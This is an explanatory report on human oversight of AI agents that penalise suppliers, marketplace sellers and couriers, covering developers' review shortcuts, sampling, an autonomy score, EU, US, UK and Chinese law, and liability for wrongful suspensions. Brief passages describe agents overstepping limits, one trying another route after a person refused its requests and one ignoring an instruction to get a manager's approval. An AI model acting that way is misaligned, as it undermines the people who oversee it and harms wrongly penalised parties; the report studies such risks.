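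A retailer could adopt the first half of this proposal, but not the second, because it has no voters. It could add to the managers' ordinary cases 50 false flags about suppliers it has recently inspected. If the managers confirmed 15 of them, their error rate would be about 30 percent, with a plausible range of 18 to 45 percent. The retailer should repeat the test, because habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on Kentucky judges, who adjusted their decisions to a new risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits.

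### How developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, to learn how people oversee agents at work rather than in experiments. Most of the developers used software agents every day.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, for example on what it could delete, and worked out a plan with it. Breaking a large task into small ones made the results easier to check. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Those who did mostly glanced at its progress or noticed that it was taking unusually long. When an agent went wrong halfway through, one developer found it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it.

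Most of the checking came at the end, and it was difficult because the developers had not written the code themselves. If they asked the agent to fix one fault, it might change something else, so they had to review everything again. To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
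- They skimmed the results for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than a person can read. A manager with 134 cases would probably be tempted to do the same, and might read the agent's summary instead of the shipping papers or treat a complete log as proof that the finding was right. The fourth shortcut is especially risky for a supplier whose documents the manager cannot read. Some developers also gained confidence when two agents agreed, although both agents may have made the same mistake.

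The comparison has limits. Developers can run code to see whether it fails, and they can often restore an earlier version. A manager has no test that shows whether a supplier is guilty, and lifting a suspension does not bring back lost orders. Developers also suffer from their own bad code, whereas a wrongful suspension mostly hurts the supplier. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks. The interviews are good evidence that skilled people take these shortcuts, but they do not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

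### How much a random sample can prove

Suppose the retailer lets its agent place 1,200 shipment holds in a year without approval. A manager then reviews 100 of them at random and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is e, the probability of this result is (1 − e)^100, which falls to 5 percent when e is about 3 percent. The manager can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 3 percent, which could still mean about 36 wrongful holds in the year. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 percent, the manager would have to review about 300 holds without finding a mistake.

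This calculation assumes that the manager recognises every wrongful hold. If the manager overlooks 30 percent of them, as in the earlier example, a clean sample of 100 allows for an error rate of about 4.2 percent.

Sampling also helps few suppliers directly. If the manager reviews 100 of the 1,200 holds, each wrongly held shipment has only a one in 12 chance of being among them. The sample is meant to reveal faults in the system, such as a wrong capacity figure that affects many cases. Rare and severe actions need separate checks because a general sample would include few of them. If the agent had also made 20 suspensions, a random sample of 100 from all its actions would probably contain only one or two, so the manager should review all 20.

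### A score for autonomy

Once a firm has decided where people should step in, it may want to check whether its agent still consults them. Trumpler and colleagues propose a score for this, based on three ways a person and an agent can share a task. In delegation, the person hands the task to the agent. In consultation, the agent keeps the task but asks the person for information or approval. In collaboration, they work on it together.

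The formula uses only the first two. The initiative rate (IR) is the share of tasks that the agent created itself instead of receiving them from someone else. The consultation rate (CR) is the share of tasks on which it consulted someone. The autonomy score is

w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

The firm chooses the weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1. If the retailer's agent carries out 1,000 tasks, creates 600 of them itself and consults a manager on 100, equal weights give a score of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75.

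The researchers tested the score in 240 runs of a ten-week Beer Game, the supply chain simulation described earlier. They instructed one player at a time to act at one of five levels of autonomy, which ranged between leaving every decision to the user and acting without involving the user. The other three players stayed at the middle level. The simulated user approved every request.

Higher autonomy was associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer in the game, but it had no clear relationship with costs for the factory or the wholesaler. The evidence for the two effects is weak because their p-values were 0.028 and 0.018, and a common correction for testing four players would require a value below 0.0125. Most autonomy scores were also high (the average was 0.83), so the test included few agents with little autonomy.

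Trumpler and colleagues suggest that the game's retailer may benefit from closer human oversight, but their test cannot show this because the simulated user never refused anything or offered advice. Any effect on costs must have come from chance or from how the instructions changed the agent's behaviour. The researchers conclude that autonomy describes how an agent makes decisions and is a weak indicator of how good those decisions are.

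The score can still show that an agent has started to consult people less often, but it weights every task equally. If 10 of the 1,000 tasks were suspensions and the clothing retailer's agent stopped asking for approval on all of them, its score would rise only from 0.75 to 0.755. The retailer should therefore calculate the consultation rate separately for each type of enforcement action. A low score also doesn't mean that oversight works, since a manager who approves everything lowers it as much as one who reads the evidence.

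### What reviewers need

Jenkins and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting cases.

A manager needs to see the shipping document, the inspection report and the supplier's reply, because the agent's summary may leave out the detail that would clear the supplier. The manager should also see what the agent has already done to the same supplier and which parts of the action the firm could later undo. Green cites research suggesting that people use algorithmic advice better if they first make a preliminary decision of their own. The retailer could therefore hide the risk score until the manager has written down a preliminary decision. This would reduce deference but not eliminate it, since the medical experts also made their own estimates first and still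 sometimes abandoned correct ones.

The retailer should work out how many cases its managers can review properly and set the monitoring threshold to match. If the managers have 200 hours and each case takes three, they can review about 66 cases. Flagging 134 suppliers would force them to skim, so it would be better to investigate the 66 strongest cases and take no severe action on the rest.

A manager must be able to reject the agent's proposal, choose a milder action or ask for more evidence without permission from the team that runs the software. The refusal must also bind the agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from an agent. The agent then tried another approach, and the person could not tell whether it still stayed within the limit. If a manager refuses a suspension, the purchasing system should also block a series of holds that would have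 the same effect.

**The retailer should not penalize managers for disagreeing with the agent.** Some public agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval whenever staff override an algorithm. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. The retailer could ask managers for equally detailed reasons whether they confirm or refuse a suspension. It should not reward them for agreeing with the agent or for closing cases quickly. A quota for disagreement would be no better, because managers would have to reject some correct findings to meet it.

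Managers also face unequal consequences for their mistakes. A manager who clears a supplier that later turns out to use forced labour will probably hear about it, but one who confirms a wrongful suspension may never find out, because the supplier has gone. The retailer can reduce this imbalance by reinvestigating some confirmed suspensions as thoroughly as it investigates the breaches its managers missed.

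## What does the law require before a supplier, seller or courier is cut off?

Whether a firm must have a person review its agent's decision depends mainly on who is being cut off. In the EU, a courier on a delivery platform has the right to have a person decide before the platform suspends their account. A marketplace seller can usually have staff review a complaint afterwards. A company that supplies a retailer mostly has no right to either. Courts have applied some of these rules to credit scores and drivers' accounts, but applying them to an agent that suspends suppliers is an inference.

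Many of the rules come from EU regulations, which apply directly, or EU directives, which take effect through national laws. Several were changing in late 2026.

### Companies that supply goods

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26(2), the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

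For an agent that makes business decisions, these duties depend on Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas. None of these areas covers trade between companies. The closest is employment, which includes systems that decide whether to end "work-related contractual relationships" or that monitor the people in them. This wording concerns individuals, so Article 14 almost certainly does not apply if the clothing retailer's agent suspends a manufacturer with 600 employees, even though the employees may lose their jobs. A freelance pattern cutter who works for the retailer would have a much better claim to protection.

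Even the pattern cutter would have to wait, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists employment among the areas covered by the new timetable. Article 111(2) also exempts most systems already in use when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly.

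One AI Act duty already affects the retailer's suppliers. Since August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A supplier's employee who answers the agent's questions about a missing factory should therefore know that an AI is asking, but Article 50(1) does not give the employee a right to speak to a person instead.

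The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive comes closer to regulating suspensions. It requires very large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their supply chains and to act on what they find. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* narrowed it in February 2026. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and national laws must apply it from 26 July 2029.

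Suppose the clothing retailer is large enough and finds children sewing in a supplier's factory. Article 11(7) governs harm that is already happening, and Article 10(6) sets nearly identical rules for harm that might happen. The retailer would have to proceed roughly as follows:

1. It tries other measures, such as a correction plan with deadlines, contractual promises from the supplier, or changes to its own purchasing.
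2. If those fail, it considers suspension as a last resort. It first assesses whether suspending the supplier would foreseeably cause harm "manifestly more severe" than the child labour. If so, it does not have to suspend.
3. If it does suspend, it gives the supplier reasonable notice and takes steps to limit the harm the suspension causes.
4. It keeps the suspension under review and works with the supplier on a stronger correction plan if that has a reasonable chance of success.

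The suspension covers only the activities concerned and applies only where the law governing the contract allows it. It should end once the retailer and the supplier have dealt with the harm. The 2024 version of the directive could require a company to terminate the relationship in severe cases, but the amendment replaced this with temporary suspension, as JD Supra's *Simplification of EU Sustainability Legislation* also notes.

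An agent that suspends every supplier with a score above 90 skips most of the steps in this procedure. The score does not show whether an earlier correction plan failed or whether the 600 workers could find other jobs. The comparison matters in cases like Nike's decision to stop buying footballs from Saga Sports, because the stitchers stood to lose their income along with the manufacturer.

However, the directive does not require a person to make the comparison. A language model could draft the assessment, send the notice and schedule the review. The articles on suspension rule out an instant cut-off more clearly than an automated one. A retailer that relied on a model would still have to defend the assessment to a supervisory authority, which may be able to fine the retailer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

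A retailer could argue that the directive only specifies when it *must* suspend a supplier, and that its contract lets it suspend earlier. This is reasonable for breaches that harm nobody, because the directive concerns harm to people and the environment and may not cover a supplier that used an undeclared factory with decent conditions. The argument is weaker where there is harm, because the directive also requires the retailer to take appropriate measures to end it. If a supplier employs children, for example, dropping it on the first day might leave them working for another buyer. No court will settle the question under these rules for some years.

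The amendment removed one possible safeguard, the duty of companies to consult workers and other affected people before deciding on a suspension. Article 4 bars national parliaments from departing from the rules on most due diligence steps, but it does not list the paragraphs on suspension among those rules. A country could therefore require a human decision or restore the duty to consult.

The amended directive also limits the mildest enforcement action, a request for documents. In an in-depth assessment of likely harm, a company may ask a business partner for information only if it is necessary. If the partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company must also have no other reasonable way to get the information. An agent that sent the same questionnaire to all 2,000 suppliers would probably break this rule.

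The *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct* (2018) takes a similar approach and applies to companies of all sizes, but it is not legally binding. Under the guidance, a company can respond to harm in a business relationship by continuing the relationship while it works on the problem, suspending it during that work, or disengaging. Disengagement is a last resort after attempts to reduce severe harm have failed, or where there is no reasonable prospect of change. The company should consider the social and economic effects of leaving and give sufficient notice.

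The guidance allows a faster exit if the harm is severe and the supplier takes no immediate action. Even then, somebody has to check how the supplier responded. An automatic cutoff that takes effect before the supplier has received the allegation cannot meet that condition.

**National rules.** Some countries already protect suppliers. Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act of 2021, as enacted, required a company to end a relationship only if the violation was very serious, the corrective plan had failed, and no milder means were available. In France, Article L442-1 of the Commercial Code requires a company to give written notice before it breaks off an established commercial relationship. The length of the notice depends mainly on how long the relationship has lasted, and 18 months' notice is always enough.

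The French rule makes an exception if the supplier has failed to meet its obligations, so the retailer's duty to give notice can depend on whether the agent's finding is accurate. The retailer may be able to end the relationship at once if the agent correctly finds a serious breach, but if the agent confused the supplier with another company, the exception does not apply and the retailer should have given notice, perhaps of many months.

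### Sellers on marketplaces

Marketplace sellers have more rights, even when they are companies. Two EU regulations protect them, and the differences between them determine whether a seller ever reaches a person.

The platform-to-business regulation of 2019, known as P2B, covers businesses established in the EU that sell to consumers there through an online marketplace. Under Article 4, a marketplace that restricts or suspends a seller must give its reasons by the time the measure takes effect. If it terminates the seller's whole account, it must give the reasons at least 30 days in advance. The reasons must refer to the specific facts, so "policy violation" is not enough. The seller can dispute the facts through the complaint system that Article 11 requires, and the marketplace must restore the service without undue delay if it revokes its decision.

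A marketplace can skip the 30-day notice period if another law requires faster termination, if national law gives it an imperative reason, or if it can show that the seller repeatedly broke its terms. An agent that counts every earlier flag as a proven breach could wrongly apply the last exception, so the marketplace should rely only on violations it has confirmed.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the platform to give the seller a statement of reasons, as discussed earlier in connection with Amazon's audit. Article 20 gives the seller at least six months to complain free of charge. Under Article 20(6), the platform must have qualified staff supervise its decisions on complaints and may not make them solely by automated means.

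| | P2B regulation | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Restrictions, suspensions and terminations of a business seller's service | Measures taken because a listing or other information is illegal or breaks the platform's terms |
| Reasons | By the time the measure takes effect, or 30 days before full termination | By the time the measure takes effect, including any use of automation |
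| Complaint | Free, within a reasonable time | Free, for at least six months |
| Human involvement | No explicit requirement | Qualified staff supervise the decision on the complaint |
| Small platforms | No duty to run a complaint system | Generally no duty to run a complaint system |

If a marketplace removes a toy seller's listing because a safety certificate is missing, the seller can use both the DSA and the P2B Regulation. If it suspends the same seller for late deliveries, the DSA may not help, because its rules on reasons and complaints cover measures against information the seller provided, such as a product description. The seller would still have the right under P2B to receive reasons and to complain, but P2B does not require a person to consider the complaint. Sellers may therefore have the weakest right to human review for some of the most mechanical penalties, those based on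 delivery metrics.

Even when Article 20(6) applies, the platform keeps much discretion. Software can make the original decision alone, and the penalty can stay in force while the complaint is pending. "Supervision" could mean that an employee reads each complaint, or that one employee approves hundreds of proposed answers at once.

A large platform can afford to have people read every complaint. Amazon received 427,067 in the second half of 2025, or about 2,300 a day. At five minutes each, about 24 people working eight-hour days could read them all. But five minutes may not be enough to investigate a disputed identity.

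The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to repeal the P2B regulation because newer laws partly overlap with it. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, a Council working document from April 2026, sets the Commission's text beside a compromise from the Council's presidency. Both texts would keep the provisions that matter most to a suspended seller, Article 4 on reasons and notice and Article 11 on complaints, until the end of 2032. The compromise would keep several other articles indefinitely, including the rules on a marketplace's terms and conditions.

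Sellers would lose some rights sooner. Article 12 requires larger marketplaces to name outside mediators. The Council's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would delete it as soon as the new law enters into force. The DSA's out-of-court bodies would partly replace these mediators, but probably not for a seller suspended over late deliveries.

None of this had become law by late 2026, so the existing P2B rules continued to apply. The Council announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. MediaLaws' legislative tracker lists a parliamentary committee vote for 10 November, but only on an opinion.

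### Sole traders, drivers and couriers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals, including people who run a business in their own name. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A suspension that stops a self-employed driver's income would normally have such an effect, but a reminder to upload an insurance certificate would not.

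In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision under Article 22. The court also read the article as a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects. If a software company scores self-employed drivers for fraud, and carriers drop nearly everyone with a low score, the software company could not escape Article 22 by arguing that its clients make the final choice. It would need one of the exceptions itself.

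Article 22(2) has wide exceptions. It allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) lets the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An exception therefore moves human review from before the suspension to after it, and this delay may matter more to a driver with no savings than the quality of the review.

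How often firms can use the contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. A strict reading would allow automation only if people could not make the decision themselves. The Council's April compromise would keep the prohibition but add an explanation that automation can be necessary even if a person could have made the decision. A carrier with 50 drivers could then find it easier to defend automatic suspensions, though it would still have to offer human intervention.

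Courts and regulators have checked whether claimed human involvement is real. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied. On this reasoning, a manager's approval of a suspension may not count as human involvement if the manager has read only the agent's summary.

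In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian delivery company, €5 million for unlawful use of riders' data. The investigation began after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence. The company's system sent him a standard message after his death, saying his account had been deactivated for breaking the company's terms.

An affected person also has a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that a company must clearly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough. A language model's own account of its reasons is weak support for such an explanation, so the firm also needs the stored evidence and the rule that triggered the action.

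Couriers have the clearest protection. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) into national law. It covers platforms, including many food delivery apps, that organise paid work by individuals and use automated systems to monitor or make decisions about them. Its rules on automated management protect both employees and self-employed people.

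Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any equally harmful decision. The platform must also employ enough people for oversight, train them, and give them the authority to override the software. It may not discipline them for using that authority. The retailer's compliance managers need the same protection.

Once a platform decides to suspend a courier, Article 11 also requires it to explain the decision in writing by the day the suspension takes effect and give the courier someone to talk to. If the courier requests a review, the platform must reply with reasons within two weeks. If the decision violated the courier's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if that is no longer possible, offer compensation.

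Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies. If a customer reports on Saturday night that a courier has threatened her, the software may not suspend the courier's account by itself. The platform needs an employee on call to make that decision. This adds cost, but the employee could decide within minutes.

The directive leaves some gaps:

- Article 11 does not apply to couriers who also count as business users under the P2B regulation. They must rely on P2B for reasons and complaints, although Article 10(5) still protects them. If the P2B provisions expire at the end of 2032, somebody will have to amend one of the two laws to avoid leaving these couriers without either.
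- A courier in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.
- A trucking company with ten employees is not a person performing platform work, so a retailer's agent can drop it without following these rules.
- The directive requires a human decision but does not specify how long the person must spend on it. The Amsterdam ruling suggests that a symbolic click would not be enough.

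From December 2027, the AI Act's oversight duties should also apply to systems that decide whether to end a courier's work, because the Act lists this use as high-risk. Article 26(11) will then require the deployer to tell the courier that it uses such a system, and Article 86 will give the courier a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

### Laws that push firms to block quickly

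Other laws punish a firm for acting too late. The strongest pressure comes from US sanctions, under which a firm can be fined even for an unwitting violation. In 2025, the maximum civil penalty for most violations was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was larger. A US company that holds a sanctioned person's property must freeze it and report the freeze to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) within ten business days.

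Such liability lowers the threshold for a suspension, which the earlier formula, W / (W + M), put at 75 percent. Suppose that dealing with a guilty supplier also exposes the retailer to $1.4 million in penalties. The loss that a justified suspension prevents, M, rises from $100,000 to $1.5 million, and the threshold falls to about 17 percent. A flag that is right 27 percent of the time, far too weak before, now justifies a suspension. If the retailer counts only its own $20,000 loss from a wrongful suspension and ignores the supplier's losses, the threshold is about 1 percent.

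The duty to freeze property applies to sanctioned persons and companies they own, not to people with similar names, so the law does not require the retailer to suspend everyone its software flags. The retailer can hold the payment while an analyst checks the match, which prevents the same violation as ending the relationship. Sanctions law is therefore a strong reason to automate a short hold but only a weak one to automate a termination.

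If a US bank freezes an innocent company's money because of mistaken identity, the company can request its release through a special OFAC procedure. A person then examines the case, but the company has to start the procedure itself.

EU sanctions rules put less pressure on firms than US rules do. Under Article 10 of Regulation 269/2014, one of the main EU sanctions laws against Russia, a firm is not liable if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that its actions would break the rules. The UK moved closer to the US approach in June 2022, when it allowed civil fines for financial sanctions breaches even if the firm had no reason to suspect a breach.

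The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act presumes that goods from Xinjiang, or from companies on the Act's list, were made with forced labour. The importer must rebut this with "clear and convincing evidence" or show that the Act does not apply, for instance by tracing the cotton to a farm in another country.

Suppose the retailer's supplier has a contract and an invoice for Brazilian cotton but no record of which mill spun it. The missing record is weak evidence about whether anyone was forced to work, but the retailer could lose the shipment over it. An agent that learns from detained shipments will therefore avoid suppliers with incomplete records, many of them small.

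The Act still leaves time for a person to review the gap, so there is no benefit in an agent suspending the supplier within a second of finding it. The Act governs whether goods may enter the United States and does not require an importer to end its relationship with the supplier. Customs generally has 30 days after the goods arrive to decide on a detained shipment before the law treats it as excluded. Before shipping, the retailer has weeks to request the mill records, send the order to another market where that is lawful, or buy different cotton.

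The burden of proof is different under the EU's own ban on products made with forced labour, which applies from 14 December 2027. The authorities will generally have to establish a violation before they ban a product, so importers have less reason to treat a missing document as proof of guilt.

Some EU rules set short deadlines for marketplaces, though still long enough for human review. Under Article 22 of the product safety regulation, a marketplace must carry out an authority's order to remove a dangerous product within two working days, and must process a safety notice from anyone else within three. Under Article 30 of the DSA, a marketplace must first ask a seller to correct inaccurate identity details, and must suspend the seller if it fails to do so. The seller can then use the complaint procedure, which requires a human to supervise the decision.

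These duties seldom conflict directly with the right to notice. The P2B regulation waives the 30-day notice period when another law requires faster termination, and the marketplace must then give its reasons without undue delay. The waiver covers only what the other law requires, so an order to remove one unsafe toy would not by itself allow the marketplace to close the seller's account without notice.

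### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

**United States.** No general federal law gives a supplier or seller the right to have a human decide whether to cut it off. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly all states have adopted for sales of goods, a party that terminates a contract must give reasonable notice unless the termination follows an event the parties agreed would end the contract. A contract could name the retailer's finding of undeclared subcontracting as such an event, and the notice rule would then give the supplier little protection.

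The federal INFORM Consumers Act requires marketplaces to collect and verify the identity of high-volume sellers. If a seller does not provide the details, the marketplace must give the seller ten days' notice before suspending its sales. The Act does not require a person to check whether software misread a document.

A Seattle ordinance that took effect in January 2025 generally requires delivery platforms to give couriers 14 days' notice before deactivating them, except in cases of egregious misconduct. It also gives couriers a way to challenge the decision.

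The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22. A company can now make most significant decisions about individuals automatically if it informs them, lets them respond and offers human intervention on request. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a symbolic approval should not count as human involvement in the UK either.

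The UK also has an unusually strong rule for corporate suppliers, but only in groceries. The Groceries Supply Code of Practice applies to the largest supermarket chains and Amazon. Before such a retailer drops a supplier or significantly reduces its orders, it must give reasonable notice and written reasons. The supplier can have a senior buyer review the decision and can attend an interview with the retailer's compliance officer. The notice must be long enough to allow this review. A clothing supplier has no equivalent right, although mistaken identity is no harder to correct in clothing than in groceries.

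**China.** Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets individuals request an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and refuse a decision made only by automated means. This right to refuse resembles Article 22 of the EU's GDPR but applies only if the person objects. Article 36 of the E-Commerce Law requires a marketplace platform to promptly publish any warning, suspension or termination it imposes on a seller for violating the law. Publication may help other sellers see how the platform applies its rules, but it can spread a false accusation before the accused seller can answer it.

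Chinese law can also make it risky to cut off a supplier. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 bars organisations from carrying out certain foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and companies. In February 2025, China's commerce ministry put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, on its list of unreliable entities after an investigation into whether it had boycotted Xinjiang cotton.

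A retailer that sells clothes in both the US and China could therefore face action from US customs if it keeps a supplier and from the Chinese authorities if it drops one. A message dropping a supplier is riskier in China if it cites the supplier's location in Xinjiang than if it cites a missing record. A lawyer should review the case before an agent sends either message.

### Who is entitled to a human decision?

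| Affected party | Human step the law requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Company supplying a very large EU firm | None explicitly. From July 2029, suspension over harm to people or the environment requires an assessment, notice and review | Software could do all three, and many ordinary breaches of contract fall outside the rules |
| Company supplying a large UK supermarket | Before delisting, review by a senior buyer and an interview, if the supplier wants them | Groceries only |
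| EU marketplace seller with a removed listing | Staff supervise the decision on a complaint | The penalty comes first, and most small platforms are exempt |
| EU marketplace seller suspended for late delivery | Probably none, but the seller has rights to reasons and a complaint | P2B does not require a person to consider the complaint |
| Sole trader in the EU | A person must be meaningfully involved unless an exception applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the trader can obtain human intervention | The exceptions allow the penalty to come first, and companies are not protected |
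| Courier on an EU platform | A person decides before any restriction, suspension or termination | Late national laws and superficial approvals |
| Company wrongly matched to a US sanctions list | None before the payment stops | The company must seek the release of its money |
| High-volume US marketplace seller with missing identity details | None, but ten days' notice before suspension | The notice rule does not cover other violations |

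## Who pays when an agent penalises the wrong party?

Suppose a company that sells supplier risk data has merged its files on Sunrise Apparel and the unrelated Sunrise Garments. The clothing retailer's agent reads the merged file, gives Sunrise Apparel a score of 92 and suspends the supplier without involving a manager. Sunrise Apparel never used an undeclared factory. Based on the earlier figures, the mistake costs $300,000, of which Sunrise Apparel bears $280,000.

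The supplier could claim its loss from the retailer, and the retailer could then claim against the vendor of the agent software. Either could also claim against the data provider. Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents, and the best known concerns an airline's chatbot, so most of the analysis below applies general law to this invented case.

### The agent's act counts as the retailer's

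The retailer can't escape a claim by blaming its agent. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for US states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, describes an "electronic agent" as a tool of the person who uses it, and its introductory note explains that such a program binds its user even if nobody reviewed the transaction. Every US state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act covers the performance of existing contracts as well as new ones, so it can apply to a suspension if the parties agreed to deal electronically.

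The drafters mostly had simple programs in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts within preset limits. They foresaw that later programs might learn from experience and change their own instructions, and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. If courts accepted a retailer's argument that it never chose what a language model did, a firm could avoid responsibility by buying less predictable software.

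Article 7 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2025), attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system to perform it, unless the parties agreed otherwise. This applies even if the outcome was unexpected. The official guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three point to the retailer, even if the vendor runs the software on its own servers. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

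An optional article lets a firm disown an action it could not reasonably have expected, but only if the other party knew or should have known this. If the agent suspended all 2,000 suppliers in one night, a supplier that immediately sold the retailer's shirts elsewhere might not be able to rely on the notice. The exception would hardly help the retailer against Sunrise Apparel, because confusing two similar names is a familiar error and a supplier that receives one ordinary notice has little reason to think the retailer didn't mean it.

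In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on a chatbot's advice that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and Sookman (2024) reports that the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. This was a small consumer claim about wrong information, so it supports the supplier only on the point that a firm cannot treat its software as a separate party.

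The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, took a similar view in a non-binding statement in July 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce reasons that an AI system cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. A firm therefore cannot be vicariously liable for an AI system in the way an employer can be for an employee. The supplier would have to show that the retailer itself broke the contract or was careless. A contract claim is usually easier, because a firm that breaks a contract is generally liable even if it took care.

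### Why the supplier may still recover little

Even if the suspension counts as the retailer's own act, the contract may have allowed it. Buyers can rarely prove hidden subcontracting before they suspend a supplier, so they have a reason to ask for the right to suspend on suspicion, and a small supplier may have to accept that term.

| The contract lets the retailer suspend a supplier | What a court would ask | Sunrise Apparel's position |
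|---|---|---|
| That used an undeclared factory | Did it use one? | Strong |
| That the retailer reasonably suspects of using one | Did the evidence at the time justify the suspicion? | Uncertain |
| At the retailer's sole discretion | Did the retailer act in bad faith or irrationally? | Weak |

Even without such a clause, section 2-609 of the US Uniform Commercial Code lets a buyer with reasonable grounds to doubt that a supplier will perform send a written demand for assurance. Until the assurance arrives, the buyer can suspend its own performance if that is commercially reasonable. The section does not let the buyer withhold payment for shirts it has already received, and an agent that suspends a supplier without sending the demand has not followed it.

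Courts sometimes limit a firm's discretion. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a ship's engineer disappeared at sea, and his contract denied his widow a death benefit if, in the company's opinion, he had caused his own death. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the widow because the company did not have strong enough evidence to conclude that he had killed himself. Sunrise Apparel could argue that a score nobody examined is an equally poor basis for an opinion. But that case concerned an employee, and English courts are more reluctant to apply this test to a plain right to end a commercial contract.

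New contract terms could weaken the supplier's position further. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not adopted, offers businesses a choice of clauses for automated dealings. Under some of these clauses, a firm does not bear the legal effects of an "unexpected outcome", which the parties can define as an action that departs from the settings the user chose.

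Under that definition, the retailer would remain responsible for suspending Sunrise Apparel at a score of 92, because it had set the threshold at 90. If the retailer had told the agent to get a manager's approval and the agent ignored this, the retailer could try to disown the suspension. Sunrise would then reply that its orders had remained in force and the retailer should have accepted the shirts. One version requires a firm to give prompt notice if it wants to disown an action, so Sunrise would at least know whether to treat its orders as still in force.

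The supplier also has to show what it lost through a breach. Many framework contracts set prices and standards without obliging the buyer to place any orders. Suppose $80,000 of Sunrise Apparel's loss comes from orders the retailer placed and then cancelled, and $200,000 from orders the supplier expected but never received. The retailer was free to stop ordering, so the supplier would probably recover only the $80,000.

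Suing may not be worthwhile for a supplier even when $80,000 is at stake. With a 70 percent chance of winning and $40,000 in legal costs that it cannot recover, the supplier would gain $16,000 on average. If suing also creates a 20 percent chance of losing a customer worth $100,000 a year in profit, the expected loss from that risk is $20,000 in the first year alone.

### What the software vendor pays

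If the supplier sues and wins, the retailer may want the vendor to reimburse it. The Foley & Lardner guide, a law firm's advice to manufacturers, describes two common obstacles. Standard AI contracts typically cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid, often one year's subscription. They also exclude consequential damages, which are indirect losses from a failure, such as lost production.

Suppose the subscription costs $30,000 a year. The table shows who bears the $300,000 loss, leaving out legal costs.

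| Party | Supplier does not sue | Supplier wins $80,000 and the vendor pays up to its cap |
|---|---|---|
| Sunrise Apparel | $280,000 | $200,000 |
| Retailer | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Software vendor | $0 | $30,000 |
| Data provider | $0 | $0 |

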